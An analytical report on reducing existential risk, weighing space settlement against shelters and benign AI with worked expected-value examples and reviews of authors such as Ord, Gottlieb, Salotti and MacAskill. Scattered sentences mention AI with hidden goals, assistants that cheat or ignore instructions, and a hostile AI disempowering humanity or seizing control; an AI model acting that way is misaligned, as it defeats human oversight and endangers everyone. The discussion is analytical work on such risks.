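Ideas that lead people to accept tyranny or harmful values can travel at the speed of light. A message reaches Mars in about three to 22 minutes, so distance within the Solar System gives almost no protection. A message to another star takes years, but it can still change minds when it arrives. Ord regards tyranny and the permanent lock-in of bad values as partly correlated across planets, so if either takes hold on one planet, it is somewhat more likely to take hold on others.

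Isolation would block harmful ideas, but also warnings, corrections and medical advances. An isolated settlement could also become a tyranny without any outside influence, and nobody outside would know. Rendall accepts that settling other planets could be bad overall if most settlements became dystopias, even if some did very well.

He also suggests that some groups might give up modern technology, or lose it in a disaster, and survive for a long time in Neolithic conditions. They could do this only on a planet where people can live without machines. Their survival would prevent extinction, but if they were all that remained of humanity and could never recover, the outcome would still be an existential catastrophe.

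#### Vacuum decay

Some dangers could destroy a whole region of space, however many people lived there. The usual example is vacuum decay. The vacuum is the lowest-energy state that space seems to have, but a lower one may be possible. If a small bubble of a lower-energy state formed, it would expand at close to the speed of light and change the laws that hold atoms together. It would destroy everything it reached without warning.

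The measured masses of the Higgs boson and the top quark suggest that our vacuum may be unstable in this way, but also that it would last vastly longer than the present age of the universe before decaying by itself. Cosmic rays have been colliding for billions of years at higher energies than any particle accelerator can produce, apparently without starting a bubble. The natural risk therefore seems extremely small. No one knows whether any future technology could cause vacuum decay, deliberately or by accident.

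If one person could destroy everything, more settlements might increase the danger. A reader of Thorstad's essay pointed out that extinction usually requires everyone to die, which becomes harder as humanity grows. But a larger population is also more likely to include someone who wants to destroy everything.

Suppose that in each century, every settlement has a 10% chance of dying out independently of the others and a 1 in 10,000 chance of triggering vacuum decay. The total risk of extinction per century is about 10% with one settlement and reaches its lowest point, about 0.05%, with four. It then rises to about 1% with 100 settlements and 9.5% with 1,000, almost as high as with one. The civilisation would have to stop spreading or find some way to keep every settlement from using the technology that could trigger vacuum decay.

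Even vacuum decay has a limited range. Once the expansion of the universe has put all but the nearest galaxies out of reach, a bubble that started in one group of galaxies could never arrive in another, so settlements in different groups would be independent of each other. The settlers' ancestors would have had to set out long before, while the journey was still possible.

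## Whether settlement can sustain itself, and what new dangers it brings

A settlement on another planet can protect humanity only if its people can live without Earth. Until then, a disaster that ends shipments from Earth also kills the settlers a few years later, however far away they are.

### How many people a settlement needs

Some of the smallest estimates come from studies of reproduction. Marin and Beluffi (2018), in *Computing the minimal crew for a multi-generational space travel*, simulated a voyage of many generations to a planet of the nearest star and found that a crew of 98 was enough, but emphasised that this was a lower limit. According to *World ships* (2020), a population founded by 150 people on a ship with room for 500 also stayed in good health for more than 6,000 simulated years.

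In earlier work, Moore recommended 150 to 180 people and Smith recommended 14,000 to 44,000. Marin and Beluffi explain that Moore needed more couples because his simulation gave them only a short period in which to have children, while Smith wanted to preserve as much genetic diversity as possible.

Smith's larger populations would keep more of their genetic diversity. If *N* people in each generation have children and choose partners at random, a standard formula from genetics gives the share of the original diversity left after *t* generations as (1 − 1/(2*N*))^*t*. Over 240 generations, or about 6,000 years, a population with *N* at 110 keeps about a third of its diversity, compared with 79% at 500 and 99% at 14,000. But settlers could slow the loss by choosing partners carefully or by taking frozen sperm and embryos, which weigh almost nothing. Genetics is therefore unlikely to determine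 the minimum population.

Salotti (2020), in *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet*, asks instead whether a small group would have enough time to do all the necessary work. He estimates that 31.25% of a population's total time is available for work, after sleep, meals and rest, and allowing for children and old people. That is ten hours a day, every day, for the three quarters of people who can work, although he counts cooking, raising children and social activities as work.

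Suppose activity *i* would take a person living alone *r*ᵢ hours a year. If *n* people share it, Salotti assumes that each spends only *r*ᵢ/*n*^αᵢ hours on it. The exponent αᵢ is close to one for a job like running a single air system for everybody, and close to zero for a job that people have to do for themselves. The settlement can survive if each person's hours across all activities total less than 31.25% of the year. With Salotti's figures for Mars, the smallest group that meets this condition has 110 people.

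The result is very sensitive to the amount of work. For example, with every exponent at one half, the minimum would rise to 440 if each activity took twice as long as expected, and to 11,000 if each took ten times as long. Salotti calls his figure a rough estimate. He assumes that the settlers start in a viable state and can find the minerals they need, and he leaves later studies to calculate the probability that accidents, infertility or fighting would destroy such a small society.

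| Estimate | People | What it counts | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marin and Beluffi | 98 | Births, deaths and inbreeding | The work needed to survive |
| Salotti | 110 | Hours of work | The probability of collapse |
| Moore | 150–180 | Births and family structure | The work needed to survive |
| Smith | 14,000–44,000 | Genetic diversity | The work needed to survive |

Others think a settlement would have to be much bigger than Salotti's. *Mars Colonization* cites an estimate by Impey that a colony needs at least 5,000 people to survive long term. Elon Musk, the founder of the rocket company SpaceX, has often spoken of a million people on Mars.

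*An Exploration of Mars Colonization with Agent-Based Modeling* (Arguello, Hammer and colleagues, 2023) models a settlement that can start with 4 to 152 people of four personality types. The settlers begin in a finished habitat that produces food, air and water, and a supply ship is due every 78 weeks. This setup is reasonable for studying how stress and accidents affect an outpost, but it can't show how many people could manage without the ship.

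### Air, food and machines

Engineers have tried several times to keep people alive in sealed buildings. The most famous attempt was Biosphere 2 in Arizona, where eight people lived from 1991 to 1993 among plants and animals under more than a hectare of glass. They grew most of their own food but went hungry. Oxygen fell from about 21% to about 14% of the air, mainly because microbes in the rich soil used it up, and the managers had to pump in more.

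Smaller and simpler systems have done better. In the 1970s, Soviet researchers kept a crew of three in BIOS-3, a Siberian facility, for 180 days, recycling nearly all the air but bringing in part of the food. Chinese volunteers took turns living in Lunar Palace 1 in Beijing for 370 days in 2017 and 2018, and its operators reported that it recycled about 98% of its materials. These results are encouraging, but both facilities drew electricity and spare parts from outside, and neither has run for even a tenth of a human lifetime.

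Settlers on Mars would not have to recycle everything, because they could melt ice for water, split the water to make oxygen, and take carbon dioxide from the atmosphere to grow plants. Salotti also describes proposals to make iron and glass from local minerals. Small leaks would therefore not be fatal as long as the machines kept working.

Replacing machines is probably the hardest part of sustaining a settlement. Salotti notes that modern vehicles, computers and robots last only about ten years. A settlement could store spare computer chips for decades, since they are small and light, but it would eventually have to make its own or do without them. On Earth, making advanced chips depends on thousands of specialised suppliers in many countries. Settlers could make simpler chips, and capable robots might greatly reduce the number of people they needed, but nobody has demonstrated a small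 industrial system that can reproduce all its own parts.

Gottlieb cites an estimate that a Martian colony would need at least a century before it could feed a million people.

Kelly and Zach Weinersmith also point out in *A City on Mars* (2023) that nobody knows whether people can have healthy children on Mars, where gravity is 38% as strong as on Earth. Almost all the medical evidence comes from adults floating in space stations, which orbit close enough to Earth for its magnetic field to block much of the radiation. If women could not safely carry a pregnancy in a settlement, it would always depend on new arrivals, however good its factories were. The Weinersmiths sensibly recommend doing decades of research first and then sending many people at once, but under that plan settlement could not protect anyone soon.

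### Where the Moon and Mars programmes stand

The longest anyone has stayed on another world is the three days the Apollo 17 crew spent on the Moon in December 1972, and nobody has landed there since. In April 2026, NASA sent four astronauts around the Moon and back on the Artemis II mission. Earlier that year, it had announced that the next mission would practise docking in Earth orbit and that a landing would follow in 2028. China plans to land people on the Moon by 2030.

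Musk said in February 2026 that SpaceX had shifted its focus from Mars to a city on the Moon. He thought the lunar city could be built in less than ten years, while one on Mars would take more than 20. His earlier forecasts were far too optimistic, as in 2016 and 2017, when he hoped to send people to Mars in 2024. The Moon is also a worse place than Mars to become self-sufficient. Salotti thinks that plants there might need full artificial lighting because lunar nights last about 14 days, and that 110 people could be too few to supply the energy.

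Launches have become much cheaper. According to Gottlieb, reaching low Earth orbit cost $54,500 per kilogram on the space shuttle and costs about a twentieth of that on SpaceX's Falcon 9, and the target for the company's larger Starship is $10 per kilogram. Putting a million tonnes into orbit would cost about $2.7 trillion at the Falcon 9 price and $10 billion at the target price, not counting the much longer journey to Mars. If Starship comes anywhere near its target, transport will stop being the main obstacle, but settlers will still have to learn how to live on Mars.

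### Whether the danger comes first

The astronomer Michael Garrett (2024) thinks AI is likely to outpace space settlement. In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, he points out that AI is mainly a computing problem and can improve very quickly, while space travel has to overcome limits on energy and materials as well as the hazards of space. AI more capable than people might arrive within a few decades, but a self-sustaining settlement might take many decades or even centuries.

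He suggests that the same thing happens to civilisations everywhere, which would explain why astronomers have found no sign of any. He uses the Drake equation, which multiplies the rate at which stars form by the fractions that develop planets, life and technology, and by the number of years *L* that a civilisation sends radio signals. With optimistic values for the other terms, our galaxy has about 0.01*L* such civilisations. If AI ends them after 100 to 200 years, there should be only one or two at any time.

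The absence of signals is weak evidence for this. In his optimistic case, Garrett assumes that about a tenth of suitable planets develop a technological civilisation. If only one in a million did, the galaxy would have only about one civilisation at a time, even if each lasted ten million years. Garrett also accepts that machines would be especially good at exploring space, so his explanation works only if the AI usually either disappears with its makers or does not spread into space. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that a civilisation that survived long enough to have AI and automated industry would probably send out at least some quiet probes or archives.

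But Garrett's comparison of the two technologies doesn't depend on aliens, and it is right on present evidence. AI models already do a large share of the programming at the companies that build them, while no one has grown a season's food on another world.

Arepo replies that economic growth driven by AI could speed up settlement, and Garrett agrees that AI is likely to be a key tool for it. Suppose a self-sustaining settlement would take 80 years at today's pace, and that in 20 years AI makes the work go ten times faster. The remaining 60 years of work would take six, so the settlement would be ready in 26 years instead of 80. But it would still come after the AI that made it possible, so it could protect people only from later dangers.

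How much a settlement reduces risk this century depends on when it is ready. Ord estimates the risk over the next century at 10% from AI and nearly 7% from everything else. If that 7% is spread evenly over the century, and a settlement halves it once ready but does nothing about AI, then a settlement ready in 80 years would remove roughly 4% of the century's total risk, and one ready in 26 years roughly 15%. Neither reduction is drastic. The larger benefit would come in later centuries, if people survive that long.

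### Refuges on Earth

In *Security Among The Stars*, Christopher Lankhof describes a conflict between profit and safety in space settlement. A settlement that earns its income by trading with Earth will tend to depend on Earth, and the spare capacity that would help it survive alone costs money.

A reader objected that very good shelters on Earth, able to support people for decades or even centuries, would probably be far cheaper and provide most of the same benefits. A shelter on Earth has normal gravity, and after most disasters the people inside could eventually walk out into breathable air. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* similarly argues that almost no disaster confined to one planet would leave Earth less habitable than Mars.

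A defender of settlement replied that shelters are hard to keep sealed. A resident who orders a pizza or leaves a vent open could let in the virus the shelter was built to keep out, and the mistake might go unnoticed until it was too late. On Mars, carelessness with an airlock kills quickly, so the survivors learn to be careful. The defender also argued that people are already trying to settle space, whereas there is no serious proposal for such shelters. Lankhof knew of no shelters designed to save humanity either, although he thought it would be smart to build some.

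Shelters are cheap enough that people could build several, which partly addresses the worry about leaks. Suppose a shelter has only a 30% chance of staying sealed during a pandemic, while a Mars colony has a 90% chance of escaping it. With ten shelters that fail independently, there is a 97% chance that at least one stays sealed. But if there is also a 20% chance that one design fault lets the virus into all of them, the figure falls to 78%, and the colony is safer.

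The colony could be useful without being fully self-sustaining. The same defender thought such a colony could start providing a meaningful backup by 2050 to 2060, if it could outlast a disaster on Earth and then send people back. It would need supplies for the whole period, a ship that could return without help from the ground, and enough people to start again. Ten years of supplies might be enough for a pandemic or a nuclear winter. But if everyone on Earth had died, a crew of a dozen would be too small to rebuild humanity by any published estimate, unless they had a large store of frozen embryos and some way to raise the children.

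For the next few decades, shelters look like the better protection against pandemics and nuclear winter, because people already know how to build them. They offer much less over longer periods, because a shelter can't protect anyone once the Sun makes Earth uninhabitable, and it can't grow into a civilisation that founds others.

### How expansion could create new dangers

Deudney thinks settlement would make humanity less safe. In *Dark Skies* (2020), he calls it "extremely imprudent" to treat space colonisation as a hedge against extinction, and lists six ways colonisation could cause a catastrophe. The descriptions below follow Gottlieb's summary, and the last column gives a rough judgement of how bad each catastrophe could be.

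| Danger | Possible result |
|---|---|
| New opportunities for war | Mass death and suffering, and extinction only if no settlement survives |
| Asteroids used as weapons | Extinction, if other settlements still depend on Earth |
| Weaker limits on dangerous technology | Extinction, if the technology can reach everyone |
| Totalitarian rule | Suffering, and an existential catastrophe if it is permanent and widespread |
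| Divergence into hostile species and cultures | War and suffering |
| Dangers that nobody has foreseen | Unknown |

#### Asteroids and military rivalry

Anyone who can push an asteroid away from Earth may also be able to push one towards it. Ord puts the risk from natural asteroids and comets at one in a million per century, and deflection can't remove more than that. If it created even a one in 500,000 chance of a catastrophic attack, it would do more harm than good.

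Gottlieb replies that settlements could also improve defence against asteroids. Just as a country spreads its defences over a wide area, spacecraft could be launched from several parts of the Solar System and reach more asteroids sooner. This would help against attackers as well as natural impacts, provided that the defenders controlled enough of the launch sites. An asteroid is also a poor weapon for most purposes. It could take years to arrive, other countries might see it coming, and nuclear missiles can already destroy a city in less than an hour.

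Deudney's worry is most serious while people can move large asteroids but no settlement can survive without Earth. An attack that made Earth uninhabitable would then end humanity, including the attackers. Once settlements can sustain themselves, the same attack would still be one of the worst crimes in history, but people elsewhere could survive it.

Deudney also fears that governments would give up restraints they now accept, and uses superintelligent AI as an example. Gottlieb finds this example curious because settlers would have no reason to feel safe from an AI that would threaten people wherever they lived. People will also probably have built such an AI before or during settlement. The worry is more convincing for engineered viruses. Settlers protected by airlocks and months of travel might allow experiments that Earth had banned, and if they were wrong that they could contain a virus,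 people on Earth could die.

#### Civilisations that grow apart

The philosopher Émile Torres argued in 2018 that settlement would probably cause enormous suffering. People on distant worlds would develop different cultures and beliefs, and eventually become different species. No central government could keep the peace over such distances. Each civilisation would have terrible weapons and little idea what the others intended, so striking first might seem the safest choice.

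Whether this happens depends heavily on how far apart the settlements are. Gottlieb cites Kevin Kohler, who looked at the Roman, Mongol, British and Russian empires and suggested that a government can function only if a message takes no more than about three months to arrive and an army no more than about six. Mars can be within those limits with present technology, but even the nearest star is far outside them, so Torres's argument applies mainly to settlements around other stars. Rendall, replying to Thorstad, suggests that at that distance wars would also be harder to fight and there would be less to fight about.

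Ćirković replied to Torres in a 2019 paper whose title calls colonisation "the only long-term option for humanity". He agreed that any plan for the distant future should take the risk of enormous suffering seriously, but found Torres's picture of a war of all against all largely flawed and unpersuasive. He worried more that people would believe that picture and delay or prevent a flourishing future in space.

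Ćirković is right that staying on Earth can't be permanently safe, but this doesn't show that people should leave soon. If waiting were not too dangerous, they could spend thousands of years learning how distant civilisations might live in peace and still have almost all of Earth's habitable time left.

Torres's wars would probably not cause extinction if there were many well-separated settlements, but they could make the future terrible. Preventing extinction and preventing suffering can therefore require different choices. To decide between them, Gottlieb compares two ratios of flourishing to suffering: the ratio a person thinks is needed for the flourishing to make up for the suffering, and the ratio the future is likely to have. Suppose someone thinks that 1,000 flourishing lives are needed to make up for one life of extreme suffering. That person should support settlement if it would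 produce 10,000 flourishing lives for each such life, but oppose it if it would produce only 100, even if it made extinction much less likely.

Gottlieb applies this to an example from another critic, Marko Kovic. In it, ten billion people live on Earth about as well as people do now, two billion on Venus have chronic breathing problems after a failed attempt to change its atmosphere, and half a million on Mars suffer from bone disease and radiation damage. Gottlieb argues that if all these lives are still worth living, this future is better than one without the settlements under most reasonable moral theories. He is less worried than Deudney about the loss of freedom in space, and thinks it may be a mistake to judge life there by the liberties people expect on Earth. That seems too relaxed, since a ruler who controls the air supply has a power over dissidents that no dictator on Earth has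 had.

On balance, Gottlieb thinks people should colonise space, but he says he isn't especially confident. His case doesn't require starting now.

#### More people who could destroy everything

The most serious objection about extinction concerns dangers that can reach every settlement, such as vacuum decay. Let *e* be the chance that any one settlement starts such a catastrophe in a given century. With *p* settlements acting independently, the chance that none of them does so is (1 − *e*)^*p*, and the chance that at least one does is

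1 − (1 − *e*)^*p*.

While this chance is small, it is close to *pe*, so doubling the number of settlements doubles the risk.

| Settlements | *e* = 1 in a million | *e* = 1 in a billion | *e* = 1 in a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion | 1 in a trillion |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |
| 1 million | 63% | 0.1% | 1 in a million |
| 1 billion | Almost certain | 63% | 0.1% |
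| 100 billion | Almost certain | Almost certain | 9.5% |

*what to do in a vulnerable universe* quotes Ord's version of this argument, which is that if people settled 100 billion star systems, they would face 100 billion centuries' worth of this kind of risk every century. Ord adds that settlement still reduces other risks. For a civilisation of that size to have an even chance of lasting a million years, *e* would have to be below about seven in ten quadrillion.

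The objection is much weaker within the Solar System. The danger depends on the number of groups that could start the catastrophe, and Earth already has nearly 200 countries and thousands of laboratories. Ten small settlements would add little to that number.

It also depends on whether such a catastrophe is possible. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* lists ten candidates and guesses how likely each is to be possible and, if so, how likely it is to be capable of ending a galactic civilisation. The guesses are 50% and 100% for vacuum decay, and 20% and 80% for strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself. The essay assumes that self-replicating machines that hunt down life are certainly possible, and gives them a 75% chance of being able to destroy a galactic civilisation.

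If we multiply these guesses as though they were independent, the chance that none of the ten candidates is a real threat is about 0.4%. If we leave out superintelligent AI, hostile aliens and the machines, it rises to about 26%. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on whether a well-defended star system could resist an intelligent attacker. The essay assumes that it could not, but acknowledges that this is a minority view among the people its author has talked to. If defence has the advantage, these attackers are among the dangers that settlement helps protect against, and the number of settlements matters only for physical disasters that nobody can block.

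According to the essay, the most likely motive for causing such a disaster is a compassionate wish to end terrible suffering across the galaxy. Torres's wars, which mainly threaten the quality of the future, could therefore also lead to extinction.

As a remedy, the essay proposes a system of government that travels with the settlers or ahead of them, knows every way to cause a galactic catastrophe, detects anyone who tries, and has the power to stop them. It acknowledges that this is close to a description of God and would probably require a superintelligent AI. If so, settlement on a galactic scale would depend on benign AI rather than offer an alternative to it. Every star would need its own AI, and keeping the distant copies loyal would be difficult.

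There may be time to prepare. The essay cites a forecast from the prediction site Metaculus that puts the median date for the first interstellar mission at 2248. It also points out that later ships could probably overtake the slow early ones and offer the early settlers a place in whatever system people had designed by then. Settlers who had left to escape Earth's government might refuse.

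## From events that would lower risk to actions that bring them about

Funding research, negotiating agreements and building machines each slightly change the odds of getting a benign AI or a civilisation spread over many planets, but nobody can simply choose either outcome. Muñoz Morán replied to Arepo that no single intervention is likely to change those odds much.

He is probably right. Suppose everything people do this century to bring about benign AI raises its probability by 20 percentage points, and 10,000 equally useful projects share the work. Each project then raises the probability by only 0.002 points. Real projects are far from equally useful, and a few may be worth more than thousands of others, but it is hard to tell in advance which ones.

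How much good a small contribution does depends on what it changes about the event.

### Probability, timing and form

An action can make an event that would lower risk more likely ever to happen. A method of finding hidden goals in an AI would do this if the first very capable AI would otherwise have been hostile. An action can also bring forward an event that was going to happen anyway, as cheaper rockets might do for a settlement. Or it can improve the form the event takes, perhaps by keeping a benign AI open to correction or by helping settlements make their own spare parts.

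Making benign AI or settlement beyond Earth more likely, or improving the form it takes, can change the whole of the distant future. Bringing it about earlier changes very little by itself, because a million years from now the AI or the settlements would exist either way. The main benefit of an earlier date is that humanity spends less time in danger beforehand.

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord makes a similar distinction using a graph of humanity's value at each moment, where the area under the curve is the total value of the future. Bringing all progress forward by a year shifts the curve to the left. If humanity still ends on the same date, it gains roughly one year at the final level of value and loses one year at today's level. The net gain is therefore no larger if the future lasts a billion years rather than a million, unless the final level is higher. Raising humanity's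 chance of surviving the present dangers, by contrast, multiplies the whole area.

Ord finds that advancing all progress by one year is worth about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of survival, for a future that lasts a million years and is mostly spent at a high level of value. He thinks the improvement in survival would be much easier, since the one-year advance might take as much work as everyone alive does in a year.

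Faster progress can even make the future worse. Ord argues in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* that the effect depends crucially on whether the end of humanity also comes sooner. If advancing progress by a year also brings the final catastrophe forward by a year, humanity loses a year. The exception is progress that lets humanity skip some of the risk. A benign AI that arrived early could do this, provided that the same research did not also speed up the arrival of a hostile one.

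### A worked example

The following example is this report's own, with invented numbers. Extinction risk is 1% this century. If humanity survives the century, there is a 30% chance that an event with lasting effects, such as the arrival of a reliable benign AI, then cuts the risk to one in a million per century. If no such event occurs, the risk stays at 1% per century. Every century is equally valuable.

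By the formula for constant risk, humanity can expect another 999,999 centuries after this one if the event happens and another 99 if it doesn't. Counting this century as well, survival is worth

1 + 0.3 × 999,999 + 0.7 × 99 ≈ 300,070 centuries.

Halving this century's risk raises the chance of survival by half a percentage point, so it adds 0.005 × 300,070, or about 1,500 centuries. Almost all of that gain comes from the possibility that the event happens later. If the event could never happen, the same action would add half a century.

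Raising the event's probability by one percentage point adds 0.99 × 0.01 × 999,900, or about 9,900 centuries. An increase of about 0.15 points is therefore worth as much as halving this century's risk. Both actions raise the chance that humanity reaches the safe state from 29.7% to about 29.85%, so each makes the decisive difference in about one case in 670.

The same 1,500 centuries could come from any of these changes.

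| What changes | Without the action | With the action |
|---|---|---|
| This century's risk | 1% | 0.5% |
| Probability of the event | 30% | 30.15% |
| Date of the event, if it happens | End of the century | 50 years earlier |
| Risk per century after the event | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,005,000 |

If the event is going to happen, bringing it forward by 50 years has the same effect as halving this century's risk. Improving the event's form so that the safe period is only half a per cent safer would have the same effect. But it may be very hard to make a risk of one in a million any smaller, and nobody today could tell whether they had succeeded.

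None of these actions drastically reduces later risk. Before any action, the expected risk in the next century is about 0.7%, because there is a 70% chance that the risk stays at 1%. To halve that figure, an action would have to raise the event's probability from 30% to 65%. One can therefore share Muñoz Morán's doubt and still think that some small contributions are extremely valuable.

#### If the event is more or less likely

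The result depends heavily on the 30%.

| Probability of the event | Centuries added by halving this century's risk | Increase in the event's probability worth the same |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.00005 points |
| 0.01% | 1 | 0.0001 points |
| 1% | 50 | 0.005 points |
| 10% | 500 | 0.05 points |
| 30% | 1,500 | 0.15 points |
| 90% | 4,500 | 0.45 points |

A short-lived cut in risk therefore has a large lasting benefit only if safety is likely to come later. As a rough guide, the table also suggests that people who think an event that would durably lower risk is almost certain should concentrate on helping humanity survive until it happens, while those who think it very unlikely will get more from making it likelier, if they can find a way.

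Short-term protection also compares much better when the present is very dangerous. If the risk this century were 20% instead of 1%, halving it would raise the chance of surviving the century from 80% to 90%. Doing as much good by making the event more likely would require raising its probability from 30% to nearly 34%.

Thorstad points out that the form of the safe period matters as well as its probability. Risk might fall by a factor of 10,000 but occasionally return to today's level or rise above it.

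Suppose that, in the worked example, risk returns to 1% in one century out of every hundred, at random. Humanity would then last about 9,900 centuries after the event instead of a million, and halving this century's risk would add only 15 centuries instead of 1,500. These centuries of higher risk would remove 99% of the benefit, even though the event still cut average risk by 99%.

### What others would have done anyway

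The example assumes that nobody else would have made the same contribution. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022) offer a way to drop that assumption in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*. They estimate how much good an action did by multiplying three properties of the feature of the world it brought about: significance, the average value the feature adds per unit of time; persistence, how long it lasts; and contingency, the share of that time it would have been absent without the action.

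Persistence in this framework differs from Muñoz Morán's *P*, which already leaves out what others would have done. His ten-year measure, which somebody else would have introduced in year 5, has a persistence of ten years and a contingency of 40% in this framework. Their product is four years, which is *P*.

The history of technology shows how much contingency can vary. People invented agriculture independently in at least five parts of the world, so Ord thinks whoever started it first in one place probably only made it happen sooner. Scholars disagree about whether the Industrial Revolution would have happened if it had not begun as it did. The phonetic alphabet appeared only once, so its invention may have been more contingent.

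#### Why a short delay can matter

MacAskill and colleagues use "feature" for anything from a headache to the existence of civilisation, and the choice of feature can change the contingency we calculate. Suppose one laboratory builds a benign AI that would protect humanity for 100 million years, and another would have built an equally good one ten years later. If the feature is "a benign AI exists", its contingency is only one in ten million, and the first laboratory has contributed ten years of the AI's benefits.

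But at a risk of 1% per century, humanity has about a 0.1% chance of dying out during those ten years, in which case the second laboratory would never finish. If the feature is "humanity exists", the first laboratory's contribution is worth about 0.1% of a million centuries, or 1,000 centuries. The second calculation is better here because it includes the risk of extinction during the delay. MacAskill and colleagues accept that their framework is useful for only some aspects of some events.

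This is also why preventing extinction usually has high contingency. If one person fails to make a scientific discovery, somebody else probably will, but nobody can reverse extinction. Ord considers this part of why reducing existential risk is so important.

A deadline can make an action's contingency either very high or close to zero. Suppose one team finds a way to detect hidden goals in AI in 2030, and another would have found it in 2032. The first team may save humanity if someone builds an AI able to take over the world in 2031, but if nobody builds one until 2035, the two-year lead makes hardly any difference to whether that AI is benign.

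#### Work that others will leave until last

*Visualizations of the significance* (Jakob 2022) gives a simple case. Society will carry out improvement A in the next period and improvement B in the one after, and the two are equally good and lasting. Someone who can do only one now should choose B, because that brings it forward by two periods, while doing A brings it forward by only one. So it can be better to work on something important that others won't reach for a long time than on something they are about to do.

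Knowing others' reasons for acting helps us judge what they will do. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the case for preventing catastrophes does not depend on concern for the distant future. If they are right, governments already have good reasons to do much of this work for the sake of people alive today.

Governments may not act even when they have good reasons to. *High risk, low reward* points out that safety from existential risk is a global public good, which every country enjoys whether or not it has paid. A country with 5% of the world's people receives only about a twentieth of the direct benefit to people now alive, and would prefer that others pay. Work that helps everyone but earns nobody a profit is therefore less likely to happen without an extra contribution, so such a contribution will usually have higher contingency.

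### If another civilisation replaced humanity

If humans went extinct, another civilisation might take our place. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill estimates a more than 50% chance that another species would eventually build a civilisation on Earth if humans died out but most other mammals survived. If no such species appeared, or if all life on Earth died, there would still be a roughly 50% chance, by his estimate, of settlement by aliens.

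If both chances are exactly 50%, there is a 25% chance that nobody replaces humanity. If the replacements would be as good as humanity on average, preventing extinction is worth 75% less than it first appears, a figure MacAskill gives as an example. Halving this century's risk in the worked example would then add the equivalent of 375 centuries instead of 1,500.

The discount depends on how good the replacements would be. It would be 37.5% if they were half as good as humanity, and zero if they were worthless. If they were more than a third better than humanity, preventing human extinction would make the distant future worse. That calculation leaves out the deaths of everyone alive at the time, which are reason enough to prevent extinction on almost any moral view.

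The discount also depends on the cause of extinction. A virus that killed only people would leave other mammals to evolve, while an asteroid might leave very few. Vacuum decay would destroy everything within its reach, so no discount would apply for a very long time.

MacAskill's figure probably overstates the discount if humanity would not last for all the time available. In the worked example, humanity lasts about 100 million years on average after the event. Another species might evolve after that, just as it might if humanity died out this century. Humanity's 100 million years would then mostly add to the other civilisation's time rather than replace it.

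Replacement matters most when choosing between preventing extinction and improving the future in other ways. It reduces by about the same proportion the value of halving this century's risk and the value of making the safe period more likely, so it doesn't change which is better. But it doesn't reduce the value of improving humanity's own future. In the example, if better values made every century of the safe period half a per cent more valuable, that would still be worth about 1,500 of today's centuries. This is four times the value of halving this century's risk after the full 75% discount.

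### Alignment research, agreements on AI and funding for settlement

To compare real choices, we need to estimate what an extra unit of money or work would achieve. MacAskill and colleagues connect their framework to a common method of comparing problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness. Importance is the benefit of making progress on a problem, tractability is how much progress extra work produces, and neglectedness is higher when people have done less work on the problem. Significance, persistence and contingency, the three parts of their framework, help to estimate importance.

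#### Alignment research

Alignment research mainly raises the probability that very capable AI will be benign. Companies have commercial reasons to do some of it, because customers don't want an assistant that cheats or ignores instructions. They have less reason to look for flaws that would appear only once an AI controlled an army, so that work is less likely to happen without outside funding.

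A funder would need to know how much the research improves the odds, whether anyone else would finish it before the dangerous systems are built, and whether it also speeds up their development. The research could do harm if it made AI useful enough to deploy widely but not safe enough to trust with power.

MacAskill points out that an AI that disempowered or killed humanity would probably build a growing civilisation. The long-term value of preventing this depends on whether the AI's civilisation would be worse than a human one. He suspects most of his readers think it would be. If they are right, alignment research matters because it affects which civilisation exists, as well as whether people survive.

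#### Agreements on AI

An agreement to slow down AI development could give researchers more time, but it would also delay a benign AI. In the worked example, a ten-year pause that delayed the event by ten years would be worthwhile if it raised the event's probability by more than about 0.03 percentage points. If the risk during the wait were 20% per century, the increase would need to be about 0.7 points. Both increases are small for ten years of work, so the case for waiting looks strong on these numbers.

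But a pause may not produce ten years of useful work. Researchers may need access to more capable systems to make progress, and countries outside the agreement may catch up and build those systems less carefully. Negotiators would have to know how long the agreement was likely to last, whether they could detect cheating, and what would happen when it ended. Even a short agreement could have a lasting effect if it covered the years when people built the first AI able to control the world's defences.

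#### Settlement

The most important unknown about settlement is how much risk all the settlements would still share. Suppose there is a 70% chance that no benign AI arrives, and that self-sustaining settlements would then cut risk from 1% to 0.1% per century. Raising the probability of settlement by one percentage point adds only about six centuries of expected survival, compared with 9,900 for the same increase in the probability of benign AI. Settlement would be the better choice only if that increase were roughly 1,600 times cheaper to achieve for settlement than for benign AI.

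If settlements could instead cut the shared risk to one in a million, the extra point would be worth about 6,900 centuries, and the difference in cost could easily determine which option is better. The comparison would also change if a benign AI were less reliable than the example assumes.

Governments and rich companies already pay for rockets for their own reasons, so a donation towards another rocket would probably bring settlement forward only slightly. Research on whether people can have healthy children in Martian gravity may be a better choice, because it earns little money in the short term and a settlement cannot sustain itself without the answer. A funder would need to know whether space agencies plan to do it soon.

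#### Saving the money

Someone who can't tell which choice is best could invest the money and let later generations decide. A commenter on *Should We Prioritize Long-Term Existential Risk?* objected that if people do too little about near-term risk, there may be no later generations to spend the money.

The money may also end up funding work its donors would no longer support. Jakob recalls MacAskill's example of a charity founded to help Scots in London when they were poor and faced discrimination. It still operates, though Scots there no longer need special help and its founders would probably have wanted it to do something else. With either candidate, investors have to guess how long they will be able to influence the outcome, since even a fund that grows a hundredfold is of little use if a hostile AI takes control before anyone spends it.
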